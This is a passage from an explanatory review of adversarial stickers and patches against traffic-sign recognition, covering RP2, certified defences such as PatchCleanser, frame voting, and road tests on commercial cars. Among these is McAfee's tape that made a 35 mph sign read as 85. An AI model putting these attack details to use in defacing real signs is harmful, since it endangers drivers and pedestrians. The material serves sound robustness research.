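The grey pattern's success rate against the same small network fell from 100% to under 2% when the network was trained on German signs (GTSRB) instead of American ones (LISA). Pavlitska and colleagues think this is because LISA is much smaller. Their version has 6,834 pictures, compared with 51,839 in GTSRB. If they are right, much of the original success against LISA-CNN was due to the network's small training set.

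However, these are targeted rates, which count only the cases where the network produced the label the attacker intended. According to the paper, a rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that the network classified the sign as Stop. Some of the networks trained on German signs also misread clean pictures. A targeted rate of 1.71% could therefore occur alongside a high error rate.

The number of weights explains little about which networks the patterns mislead. Pavlitska and colleagues also tested five general-purpose networks digitally, and most were harder to mislead than the traditional designs. Among those trained on LISA, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both patterns on the stop sign, although they have only 3.5 and 2.3 million weights. ResNet18, with 11 million, classified the sign as Speed Limit 45 in both cases, with 31% confidence for the grey pattern and 89% for the vivid one.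 Depth may help, but the vivid pattern still misled ResNet18, which is far deeper than LISA-CNN.

The second explanation is that the German list of classes has no other red octagon. This may make a stop sign harder to mistake, but it can't account for a perfect score, because GTSRB-CNN uses the same list and designed stickers made it misread stop signs in 80% of views in one study and about 95% in another.

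The third is that printing, weather and the camera destroyed the computed pattern. CNN-STN is the clearest example. When trained on LISA, it classified the digital stop signs as Speed Limit 45 with 89% confidence for the grey pattern and over 99% for the vivid one. Once printed, neither design worked in a single frame. The changes were almost invisible, so a small loss of colour or sharpness was probably enough to remove them. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) projected digital designs onto six real signs, placed black and white stickers where the projection showed them, and found that defences against these stickers behaved very differently from the same defences in simulation.

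Fading of the RP2 pattern in printing would explain the road results fairly well. If the pattern had faded, the stickers would have acted as plain covering, which in the same road test greatly harmed classification of the 30 km/h sign but did not harm that of the stop sign. Fading is a weaker explanation for solid black and white stickers, which lose little in printing. A digital test of the same stickers on the stop sign would help settle the question, but Bayzidi and colleagues left RP2 out of their digital comparison of individual signs because the patterns were too sensitive to image processing.

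None of the three explanations covers another discrepancy. The GTSRB-CNN design gave the attackers' intended answer in 80% of views for Eykholt and colleagues but in under 5% of frames for Pavlitska and colleagues, although both groups used mostly the same training pictures. Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, Pavlitska and colleagues left real photographs out of the calculation and relied on digital changes of rotation, brightness and position. But Feng and colleagues also used only simulated views, and they succeeded on real signs. Their simulation covered wider angles, blur and large changes in light, so it may have been closer to what a camera records.

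The two sets of results on stop signs are compatible. Designed stickers can reliably mislead some small networks about a real stop sign, and a particular set of stickers had no effect on a few larger networks. Better stickers might or might not mislead the larger networks too. Bayzidi and colleagues tested only two of their 11 networks on the stop sign, with one version of RP2, and a failed attempt is weaker evidence about a network's threshold than a successful one.

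### Patterns computed on another network

Researchers computed most of the successful designs on the same network they then tested. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tests a situation closer to that of someone who has no access to a car's network. Its researchers computed RP2 patterns on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, then tried them on four other networks, including two transformers, a newer type of network than the CNN.

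In the digital tests, the four networks classified between 44% and 67% of the altered signs correctly, compared with 96% or more of the clean ones. So a pattern made for one small network can also make larger networks considerably less accurate. These figures are averages over many kinds of sign, with no separate result for the stop sign.

The researchers also trained improved versions of the four networks with a method called LAMDA, which uses no designed stickers. A vision-language model first writes a description of each type of sign, such as a red octagon that tells drivers to stop. A text encoder turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. During training, one extra penalty pulls the network's internal summary of a picture towards the description of the right sign, and another uses the similarity between names to soften the training labels. The researchers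 then discard the text parts, so the finished network runs as fast as before.

On the real Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars, the networks improved with LAMDA got 12 of 16 readings right, compared with 6 for the ordinary networks. This doubling probably overstates the benefit, because the readings come from only four distances and are far from independent. In the digital RP2 tests, which used many more pictures, LAMDA raised accuracy by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

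The test also had no plain bars for comparison. The designed bars may have worked partly by hiding the digits, as with the ordinary stickers on the 30 km/h sign.

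## Can the failure point be calculated for a given classifier?

For a very small network, a program can determine exactly whether any covering of a given size would change how the network reads a given picture. For larger networks, researchers can only find a range for the failure point. It is no higher than the coverage of any sticker known to cause a misreading, and it is higher than any size at which a proof rules out misreadings. The best such proof for German signs seems to be one that rules out misreadings caused by a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, for 60% of test pictures. It applies only when the classifier is used with a special checking procedure.

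### Upper and lower bounds

For one picture, let $c^*$ be the smallest coverage at which some covering changes the answer. If a search finds a harmful covering of size $c_{\text{found}}$, and a proof rules out every covering up to size $c_{\text{proved}}$, then

$$c_{\text{proved}} \;<\; c^* \;\le\; c_{\text{found}}$$

Experiments with stickers give only an upper bound on the failure point. The figure of about 10% for GTSRB-CNN, from the designs by Feng and colleagues, is one such bound. A failed attempt, such as the road test of RP2 stickers on a stop sign, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because other stickers of the same size might have worked.

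Both sides must concern the same kind of covering. A proof about one square patch doesn't apply to four stickers in different places.

For a whole set of pictures, the lower bound comes from certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a proof shows that no patch of a stated size can change the correct answer. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes this as a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack. Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If certified accuracy is at least 90% for some patch size, the designed-pattern threshold at the 90% level must be above that size. The thresholds for plain covering must also be above that size, since they can't be lower than the designed-pattern threshold.

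### Exact answers for small networks

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, calculated exact answers for small networks trained on GTSRB. They built a few extra layers that turn a covering's position and colours into the covered picture, and attached them to the front of the classifier. They then used a solver, a program that either finds a covering that changes the classifier's answer or proves that none exists. The method also handles coverings whose edges fall between pixels.

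In one test, the covering was a 5-by-5-pixel square in which each pixel could change by up to a fixed share of its range. The solver proved that 12 of 21 pictures were safe with changes of up to 5%, but only two with changes of up to 40%. For the others, it found a covering that causes a misreading. A proof took two to three minutes on average, and a counterexample took less than half a minute.

That network had only 343 hidden units, and none of the networks had convolutional layers. Guo and colleagues prove that this problem, like finding the smallest harmful design, is NP-complete, so a larger network could take far longer. A real sticker can also change a pixel by more than 40% of its range.

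*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) computes lower and upper bounds on the largest change that is certain not to alter the classifier's decision, which is easier than computing the exact value. Most later work on patches changes how the classifier reaches its decision, so that it is easy to prove whether a patch could alter it, instead of seeking exact answers.

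### Counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020) base their proof in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* on counting votes. They train a network to classify a picture from one narrow vertical strip, with the rest blanked out. The network classifies the picture from every possible strip, each result counts as a vote, and the class with the most votes wins. A sticker can change a vote only if it overlaps the strip that produced it.

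If a picture is 32 pixels wide and the strips are 4 pixels wide, one strip starts at each column, because strips that run off the right edge continue on the left. This gives 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide covering columns 10 to 14 overlaps the eight strips that start at columns 7 to 14. In general, a patch of width $m$ overlaps $m + s - 1$ strips of width $s$.

At worst, the patch takes all eight votes away from the right class and gives them to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 16. If Stop has 22 votes and Speed Limit 30 has 5, the worst possible result is 14 to 13, and the answer is still Stop. With $n_c$ votes for the winning class $c$, the picture is safe if, for every other class $c'$,

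$$n_c \;\ge\; n_{c'} + 2(m+s-1) + \mathbf{1}[c > c']$$

Ties go to the class listed first, so the last term adds 1 if the rival is listed before the right class. In this example, a lead of 17 is therefore always enough, and a lead of 16 is enough when the right class would win a tie. The proof still holds if the network abstains on a strip or votes for several classes, because the patch can change each class's total by at most eight.

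An earlier method classified pictures from scattered pixels instead, which makes it harder to avoid the patch. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3-by-3-pixel patch in an 8-by-8-pixel picture, four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a single block of four pixels.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, classifying from strips 4 pixels wide gave 83.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 57.6% certified accuracy against a patch 5 pixels square. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean pictures was only 44.6%, and certified accuracy against a patch 42 pixels square was only 13.9%. Classifying from strips therefore greatly reduces accuracy on clean pictures.

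The same counting suggests how road signs would differ, though Levine and Feizi didn't test any. Suppose the first digit of a speed limit is 8 pixels wide. Then only the 11 strips that overlap it can distinguish 30 from 80. If the network abstains on the other strips or votes for both speeds, the lead can't exceed 11, so no 30 km/h sign could get a certificate against a patch 5 pixels wide, which requires a lead of 17. A stop sign might reach that lead, because nearly every strip contains letters or part of its outline and the German list has no similar sign.

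The proof doesn't depend on the patch's height, because each strip runs from the top of the picture to the bottom. If a stop sign 76 cm across fills the picture, an upright bumper sticker is about 3 pixels wide and touches at most five columns, so the proof covers it. Placed horizontally, the same sticker is about 11 pixels wide, and the proof would require the right class to lead by at least 28 out of 32 votes.

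### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a method that uses an ordinary classifier that processes most of the picture. The method covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, and compares the classifier's outputs. If a mask completely covers a sticker, the sticker's pattern can't affect the output for that masked picture.

The first step is to choose masks so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, masks of width $p + s - 1$ are wide enough for a patch of width $p$. For a 5-pixel patch in a 32-pixel picture, a spacing of 5 requires masks 9 pixels wide at six positions in each direction, or 36 masks in all.

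The classifier then reads the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that answer. If they disagree, it tests each minority answer by keeping the mask that produced it, adding each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and running the classifier again each time. If a minority answer never changes, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

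Suppose a sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as Speed Limit 80. PatchCleanser applies 36 masks, one at a time, and the classifier might answer Speed Limit 80 for 34 of them, Stop for one that hides the sticker, and Yield for one that hides something else. PatchCleanser then tests the two minority answers by adding second masks. Under the mask that produced Yield, the sticker is still visible, so one of the second masks will hide it and change the answer to Stop, and PatchCleanser rejects Yield. Under the mask that produced Stop, the sticker is already hidden, so the second masks don't change the answer and PatchCleanser returns Stop, even though 35 of the 36 first answers were wrong.

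This works if the classifier can read the clean sign correctly with any two masks over it. That condition is also the certificate. To certify a picture, a program applies every combination of one or two masks to the clean version and checks every answer. With 36 masks, there are

$$\frac{36 \times 35}{2} + 36 = 666$$

combinations, counting each single mask once. If all 666 answers are right, no patch of the stated size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong answer:

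- The first answers can't all be wrong, because one mask hides the patch and leaves a masked clean picture, which the classifier reads correctly.
- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right answer.
- A wrong majority answer can't win by default, because the right answer would then be a minority answer that passes the second test.

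The proof covers every pattern and position, including any chosen by an attacker who knows the network and the defence. But it applies to the whole procedure, and the classifier inside may still misread the same sign when used alone.

On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. On CIFAR-10, it reached 89.1% against a 2.4% patch, compared with the 57.6% Levine and Feizi reported for the same patch size. Its main drawback is speed. With 36 masks, it took about 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture. With fewer and larger masks, it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking to save time and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's on general photographs.

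### Traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB in 2026, and it certified almost nothing with normally trained networks. They used 2,000 of the 12,630 test pictures and two networks, a small CNN with five convolutional layers for pictures 32 pixels wide and a ResNet-50 for pictures 128 pixels wide. The patch covered 2.4% of the pixels in both cases, and 36 masks gave the usual 666 combinations.

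The masks have to be larger than the patch, and each covers 8% to 9% of the picture. Each of the four masks over the centre made the normally trained CNN misread at least half of the signs. A picture loses its certificate if even one of its 666 answers is wrong, so those four masks alone ruled out certificates for most pictures. The CNN got no certificates for the 651 speed limit signs.

The remedy was mask-aware training, which places two of the defence's own masks on every training picture. The program picks both masks at random, except that half the time it takes the first from the 16 positions nearest the centre. The defence and the certification check stay the same, so the proof remains valid.

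The researchers also computed a real patch for each test picture, placed it at a random position and measured accuracy with and without the defence. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,000 pictures.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
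| Small CNN, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs because the masks caused misreadings. Mask-aware training without the defence made the small CNN more vulnerable. Combining the two helped, but lowered accuracy on clean signs by about 4 points compared with the same networks without the defence.

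With its defence, the mask-aware ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 60.0% against patches covering 2.4% of the picture. This proves that a patch of that size can't push accuracy below 50%, so the designed-pattern threshold at the 50% level is above 2.4%. Real patches of that size cut accuracy to 85.7%, so the threshold at the 90% level is no higher than 2.4%. Both accuracy figures are averages over 43 types of sign. If a stop sign fills the picture, a 2.4% patch covers about 3% of the sign.

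The gain from mask-aware training may be smaller than it looks, because the baseline's training was unusually weak. As Saxena and colleagues note, the original PatchCleanser trains its networks further with Cutout, which hides random parts of the training pictures. Their baseline used only clean pictures with changes in brightness. A network trained with Cutout might have scored well above 4.8% on the same signs, though probably below the mask-aware one. They also trained each network only once, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

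### Pictures without a certificate

A picture without a certificate may still be safe. With the mask-aware ResNet-50, 60.0% of pictures had certificates, and PatchCleanser classified 85.7% correctly under attack with the real patches. That 85.7% must include all the certified pictures, so PatchCleanser classified another 25.7% correctly without a guarantee. With normal training, that share was 69.8%. Xiang and colleagues therefore label a picture that fails the check only "possibly vulnerable".

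The check is a much harder test than the attack, because two 9-pixel masks can hide more than six times the area of a 5-pixel patch. It also requires all 666 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, only about 51% of pictures would pass. Real errors cluster on the same signs and positions, so this isn't a prediction, but it shows how a very accurate classifier can have low certified accuracy.

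The voting method is conservative for a different reason: it assumes that a patch can turn every strip it touches into a vote for the same rival class, which a real sticker might not do. A lead of 10 votes is too small to certify the prediction but may still be enough to stop a real sticker from changing it.

If a picture has no certificate, the classifier misread the clean sign when one or two blank squares covered part of it. The normally trained ResNet-50 read 99.2% of clean pictures correctly but had certificates for only 4.8%. So for at least 94% of the pictures, blank squares covering at most 18% of the picture were enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This gives an upper bound on how much of these pictures can be covered before the classifier misreads them, if someone chooses where the blank squares go. The bound is close to the 18% coverage that Bayzidi and colleagues used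 on real signs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The size limit excludes many ordinary stickers. On a 76 cm stop sign that fills the picture, the certified patch is a square about 12 cm wide. A bumper sticker is more than twice as long, so it doesn't fit inside the patch or even one of the 9-pixel masks.

Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the sign and make certificates harder to obtain. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell from 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the picture to 46.1% at 8% and 20.5% at 25%. A similar curve of lower bounds would be useful for signs, but Saxena and colleagues tested only one patch size.

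Several patches are harder to defend against than one. For two patches, PatchCleanser must try every pair of masks instead of single masks, and a certificate requires correct answers under every combination of four. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Allowing any rectangle of 1%, instead of only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects more generally that assumptions about a patch's size and position don't always hold in practice. Graffiti and leaves, for example, are often irregular and spread over several parts of a sign.

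The guarantee also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes. Shadows, rain and glare can change the whole picture, so a photograph taken under different light would need its own certificate. Levine and Feizi state that their method gives no guarantee against changes outside a patch. When they made small computed changes to every pixel, their classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

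All the patches in the traffic sign experiments were digital. The proof would apply to a printed sticker if the sticker changed only the pixels inside the patch. But a real camera may blur the sticker's edge into neighbouring pixels or adjust its exposure for the whole scene, and a detector may crop the sign slightly differently. Researchers would need to photograph the same signs with and without stickers to find out how much these effects matter.

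Certification starts from a clean picture with a known label. A car has no label for the sign in front of it, and the sign may already have a sticker on it. Certified accuracy estimates how often the defence would hold on similar pictures, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will read any particular sign correctly.

When the masking check is run on whatever picture the car sees, it has no label, so it has to compare the classifier's answers with each other. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this can't work for the pictures that matter most, the ones a sticker has made the classifier misread. Suppose a sticker makes the classifier read a stop sign as Speed Limit 80, and the clean sign would have passed the check. The mask that hides the sticker brings back the answer Stop, which doesn't match the unmasked answer, so the picture always fails the check.

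Zhou and colleagues' own method tries up to four masks at once. It looks for a first mask under which the answer stays the same whatever the next three masks hide. In a test on ImageNet with a patch covering 0.5% of the picture, it gave the right label and a valid certificate for 35.1% of the patched pictures that the plain network misread. For a 2% patch, the figure was 24.8%. The method still assumes that the sign has at most one patch and that someone has set a correct limit on the patch's size. They didn't test it on road signs, where four masks of the size that Saxena and colleagues used could hide about a third of the picture.

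### Certified results for stop signs

There seem to be no published certified results for stop signs alone. The totals from Saxena and colleagues don't show how many stop signs were certified. With normal training, the small CNN got certificates for 34 of 2,000 pictures (1.7%). An average class has about 47 pictures in a sample that size, so the 34 could in principle have included most of the stop signs or none of them.

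Stop signs probably do better than average after mask-aware training, for the same reason that random erasing should help them more than it helps speed limit signs. Signs other than speed limit signs make up 67% of the sample, so the overall result of 60.0% would be possible even if every speed limit sign still failed. About 89% of the other signs would then have certificates.

A classifier could also use the outline more explicitly. *CARE* (2022) trains a main network on 12 types of German sign, including the stop sign, and adds 20 separate networks that check for features such as an octagonal border. A reasoning step then combines the results using rules about which signs have which features. An octagon check might help when a patch hides the word, but a patch could also cause an error in that check.

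Finding a lower bound for stop signs would take little new work. Researchers could run the 666 combinations on only the stop signs in GTSRB, then repeat the check with masks for larger and larger patches until certified accuracy fell below 90%. The largest patch size that passed would be a proven lower bound for the defended classifier on those pictures. Running the search by Feng and colleagues against the same classifier would give the upper bound.

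## Do misreadings of single pictures carry over to a moving car?

A misread picture does little harm if the car reads the sign correctly in most other frames, as usually happens when a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances. But patterns designed to work at many distances have misled a detector throughout an approach to the sign, and extra frames help less when the same paint appears in all of them. Stickers designed using research networks have mostly failed to cause misreadings in cars on sale. There seem to be no published tests of how these cars read stop signs with ordinary graffiti.

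### The view from an approaching car

A sign's width in the picture grows in inverse proportion to its distance:

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

Here $W$ is the sign's real width, $Z$ is its distance, and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 2,000, a 76 cm stop sign is about 30 pixels wide at 50 metres, 61 at 25 metres and 152 at 10 metres. A fine pattern may therefore be visible only at close range, while a coarse one can be visible from much farther away.

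The viewing angle hardly changes until the car is close to the sign. If the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the camera views it 3 degrees off centre from 50 metres away, 17 degrees from 10 metres and 45 degrees from 3 metres.

Early frames are the most useful because the car still has room to stop. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 30 metres to stop, so a correct reading from 10 metres away comes too late. The car covers the stretch from 50 to 30 metres in about 1.5 seconds, which gives 36 frames at 24 frames per second but only three at two frames per second.

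### Altered signs that failed on the road

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a moving car's changing view of an altered sign would keep the sign from being misread. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. For 100 of them, they computed patterns meant to make a YOLO detector miss the sign. For another 30, they computed patterns meant to make a VGG16 classifier misread it. They had trained the classifier on German signs and 150 of their own photographs.

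They used three methods: one large change to every pixel, 20 smaller steps, and a slower search (L-BFGS) designed to keep the change small. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows the percentage of printed signs that the YOLO detector found. According to the paper, they used this detector to read all the signs, even those with patterns computed against the classifier.

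| Printed sign | Made for detector, 0.5 m | Made for detector, 1.5 m | Made for classifier, 0.5 m | Made for classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65 | 28 | 67 | 30 |
| One large step | 57 | 29 | 47 | 7 |
| 20 smaller steps | 29 | 27 | 40 | 20 |
| L-BFGS search | 34 | 33 | 67 | 34 |

From half a metre, the 20-step patterns made for the detector cut its success rate by more than half. From 1.5 metres they made almost no difference, probably because the camera could no longer pick up the fine detail. The one-step patterns made for the classifier, however, did more harm from farther away, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the patterns' coarser texture.

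The results are hard to apply to driving. At 1.5 metres the detector missed about 70% of the clean signs, which left few detections for a pattern to disrupt. The distances were also short. If each sign filled the width of the page, the two positions correspond to about 1.8 and 5.4 metres from a full-size stop sign.

The group then fixed larger prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it, running the detector on two frames per second. The detector labelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. It read the other altered signs about as well as the clean prints. Lu and colleagues concluded that a rolling majority vote, which takes the most common answer among the latest frames, could protect a car.

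None of their three methods was designed to make a pattern work from several distances, and the paper left open whether this was possible. Five months later, three of its four authors largely answered that question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed patterns that misled both YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, across sequences of digital frames. They also made physical signs that worked, though the changes had to be large.

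### Altered signs that worked on the road

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest counterexample. It targeted Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes many overlapping regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, so a pattern has to mislead it in all the regions that cover the sign. Like RP2, the program that designed the pattern averaged over many simulated views, with random sizes, rotations and backgrounds. The program could recolour only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white letters.

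They made one design to look like a person to the detector, one to look like a sports ball and one to cause any error. In photographs from 15 indoor positions, the detector did not rank "stop sign" first in 14 for each of the first two designs and in 11 for the third. Fainter versions of the designs succeeded from only two, eight and eight positions, respectively.

For the road test, the researchers put each strong design next to a clean stop sign in a car park. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph, filming at 24 frames per second.

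| Design | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames, so no rule for voting across frames could recover the right answer. It found the clean sign in every frame, so distance and blur can't explain the failures.

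These designs could recolour the entire red area, which takes far more than a few stickers, and the researchers had full access to the detector. They also showed the indoor photographs to seven other detectors. Six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures of the third design, and the seventh found one in 12. The person design fooled some detectors more often, and two of them found a stop sign in only one or two pictures.

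In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested their detector on four unusual stop signs from the photograph collection used to train it, including signs obscured by graffiti, stickers or weather. The detector found all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. Four hand-picked photographs are weak evidence about ordinary damage, especially as the detector may have been trained on them, but the results contrast sharply with those for the computed patterns.

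### Voting over 11 frames

Suppose a car takes a majority vote over 11 frames, and the classifier misreads each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails if at least six frames are wrong:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

Voting reduces errors when the classifier usually reads the sign correctly, but increases them when it is usually wrong. With $p = 0.3$, the vote fails about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single frame. With $p = 0.848$, the rate at which the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues misled LISA-CNN from a moving car, the vote fails 99.7% of the time.

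A rule that picks the most common answer tolerates slightly more misreadings. For example, five votes for Stop would beat three for Yield and three for Speed Limit 45.

The larger problem is the assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose a classifier misreads every frame on 30% of approaches, perhaps when the sun is low, and no frames on the rest. Its error rate per frame is still 0.3, but the vote also fails on 30% of approaches, so using more frames doesn't reduce the error rate.

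Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the errors in any two frames have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames give an average about as steady as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With $\rho = 0.5$, 11 frames are worth fewer than two.

Paint tends to cause the same error across frames, because the same network processes the same marks each time. Lu and colleagues noticed that a detector's ordinary mistakes looked random while the effects of altered signs were consistent, which weakens the case for their own voting proposal. Voting should help more with foliage, which doesn't stay over the same part of the sign.

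Errors can also cluster by distance. LISA-CNN classified the LOVE and HATE sign correctly only from within 10 feet, so as a real car approached, a rolling vote would have switched to Stop only in those last 10 feet, if at all.

Tracking a sign from frame to frame has similar limits. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully computed patterns can still succeed. It proposes an alarm for inconsistent detections between two frames, which would likely miss a sticker that caused the same misreading throughout the approach.

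### Tape on a speed limit sign

Some researchers have tested cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that its altered signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving. The best-known test, by the security company McAfee, used an alteration much simpler than a computed pattern.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work. The researchers began with a webcam and their own classifier. Stickers designed to fool it made it classify a stop sign as an Added Lane sign. On a 35 mph sign, the classifier was robust to partial blocking and randomly placed stickers, but designed stickers made it misclassify the sign as 45 mph. The researchers then moved to cars and tested only speed limit signs, because cars at the time didn't use stop signs to control the brakes.

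The cars were two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from Mobileye. Four designed stickers made the system read the 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find the point at which the misreading would stop, but even a single piece of black tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, still produced 85 on the display.

The tape covered only about 0.2% of the sign, assuming it was three-quarters of an inch wide and the sign measured 24 by 30 inches, but it made a 3 look more like an 8. A stop sign has no digit that a small mark could turn into a different instruction.

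The misreading also affected the car's speed. When the driver double-tapped the lever to engage cruise control, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee says this seemed to work only the first time the driver engaged cruise control. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera didn't make the same mistake, though the researchers describe that test as very limited. Mobileye replied that the tape could fool human drivers too, according to Arkansas Online.

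### Four recent cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test of commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they say only that the cars are four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

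The researchers used RP2 and two other published methods to design stickers that should make a system miss a sign altogether. They applied each method to two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six designs for each type of sign. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times per design, and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign when it should.

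| System tested | Designs tried | Designs that hid the sign | Still remembered the sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.7%. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average of 51.6% in tests on unfamiliar research networks. The two successful designs, one from RP2 and one from a method called SIB, both hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs.

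In this test the stop sign did worse than the speed limit sign, the reverse of the German road test by Bayzidi and colleagues. However, the two tests measure different failures. Stop signs may be harder to misclassify because few other signs look like them, but a detector can still miss one if its confidence falls too low to report it. Wang and colleagues suggest that some makers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms, which could make a real sign easier to suppress. Car 2 may also be unusual, since the test included only two stop sign systems.

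The researchers tested each design only three times, always in sunshine and at walking pace, so they can't rule out occasional failures. The designs were also computed using other people's networks, so stickers computed for one of these cars might fool it more often. The researchers didn't test ordinary graffiti.

No newer test seems to have examined how cars from 2025 or 2026 respond to defaced or overgrown stop signs. AMCI Testing (2026), an automotive research firm, drove over 1,000 miles with a recent version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, but it did so in fair weather and left rain and fog for the next phase of testing.

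### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues think memory may explain part of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, even though ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

Memory can't explain the stop sign results, because Car 1 resisted all six designs without it, and Car 2 had it but missed the sign. All three cars had memory for the speed limit signs, so that test can't separate the effect of memory from that of a better detector.

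In principle, though, memory helps a lot with a sign that is hard to read. If each of the 11 frames from before is misread independently at a rate of 0.848, a majority vote almost always fails, but the chance of at least one correct reading is $1 - 0.848^{11}$, or about 84%. A car that recorded a sign after one correct reading would therefore usually record this one, but it would also have more false alarms. If it wrongly detected a stop sign in 1% of frames, it would have about a 10% chance of recording a nonexistent sign over 11 frames. Real systems may require several frames to agree, since one second was the shortest display that Wang and colleagues tried.

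They also propose a formula for how often stickers would hide a sign from a car with memory:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The car's approach to the sign has length $d$ and is divided into $n$ equal bands of distance. In band $i$, the stickers hide the sign in a share $f_i$ of the frames. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, and the exponent is the number of chances it has to do so in each band. Because the formula multiplies the bands together, a single band in which the stickers seldom hide the sign can make the whole attack fail.

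Wang and colleagues applied the formula to RP2 stickers that they had computed for a research detector, and tested them on that same detector. In successive 5-metre distance bands, starting with the nearest, the stickers hid the stop sign from the detector in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames. The plain average is 56.8%. At 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs a full second to memorise the sign and 2% if it needs half a second. The researchers' average over several speeds and memorisation times is 6.6%.

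That low figure overstates the protection for a driver because the formula counts any correct reading before the car passes the sign, even one that comes too late to stop. Beyond 20 metres, the stickers hid the sign almost completely, and most of the correct readings came within 15 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The formula also treats the bands as independent. If errors are shared between bands, the stickers would succeed more often than it predicts.

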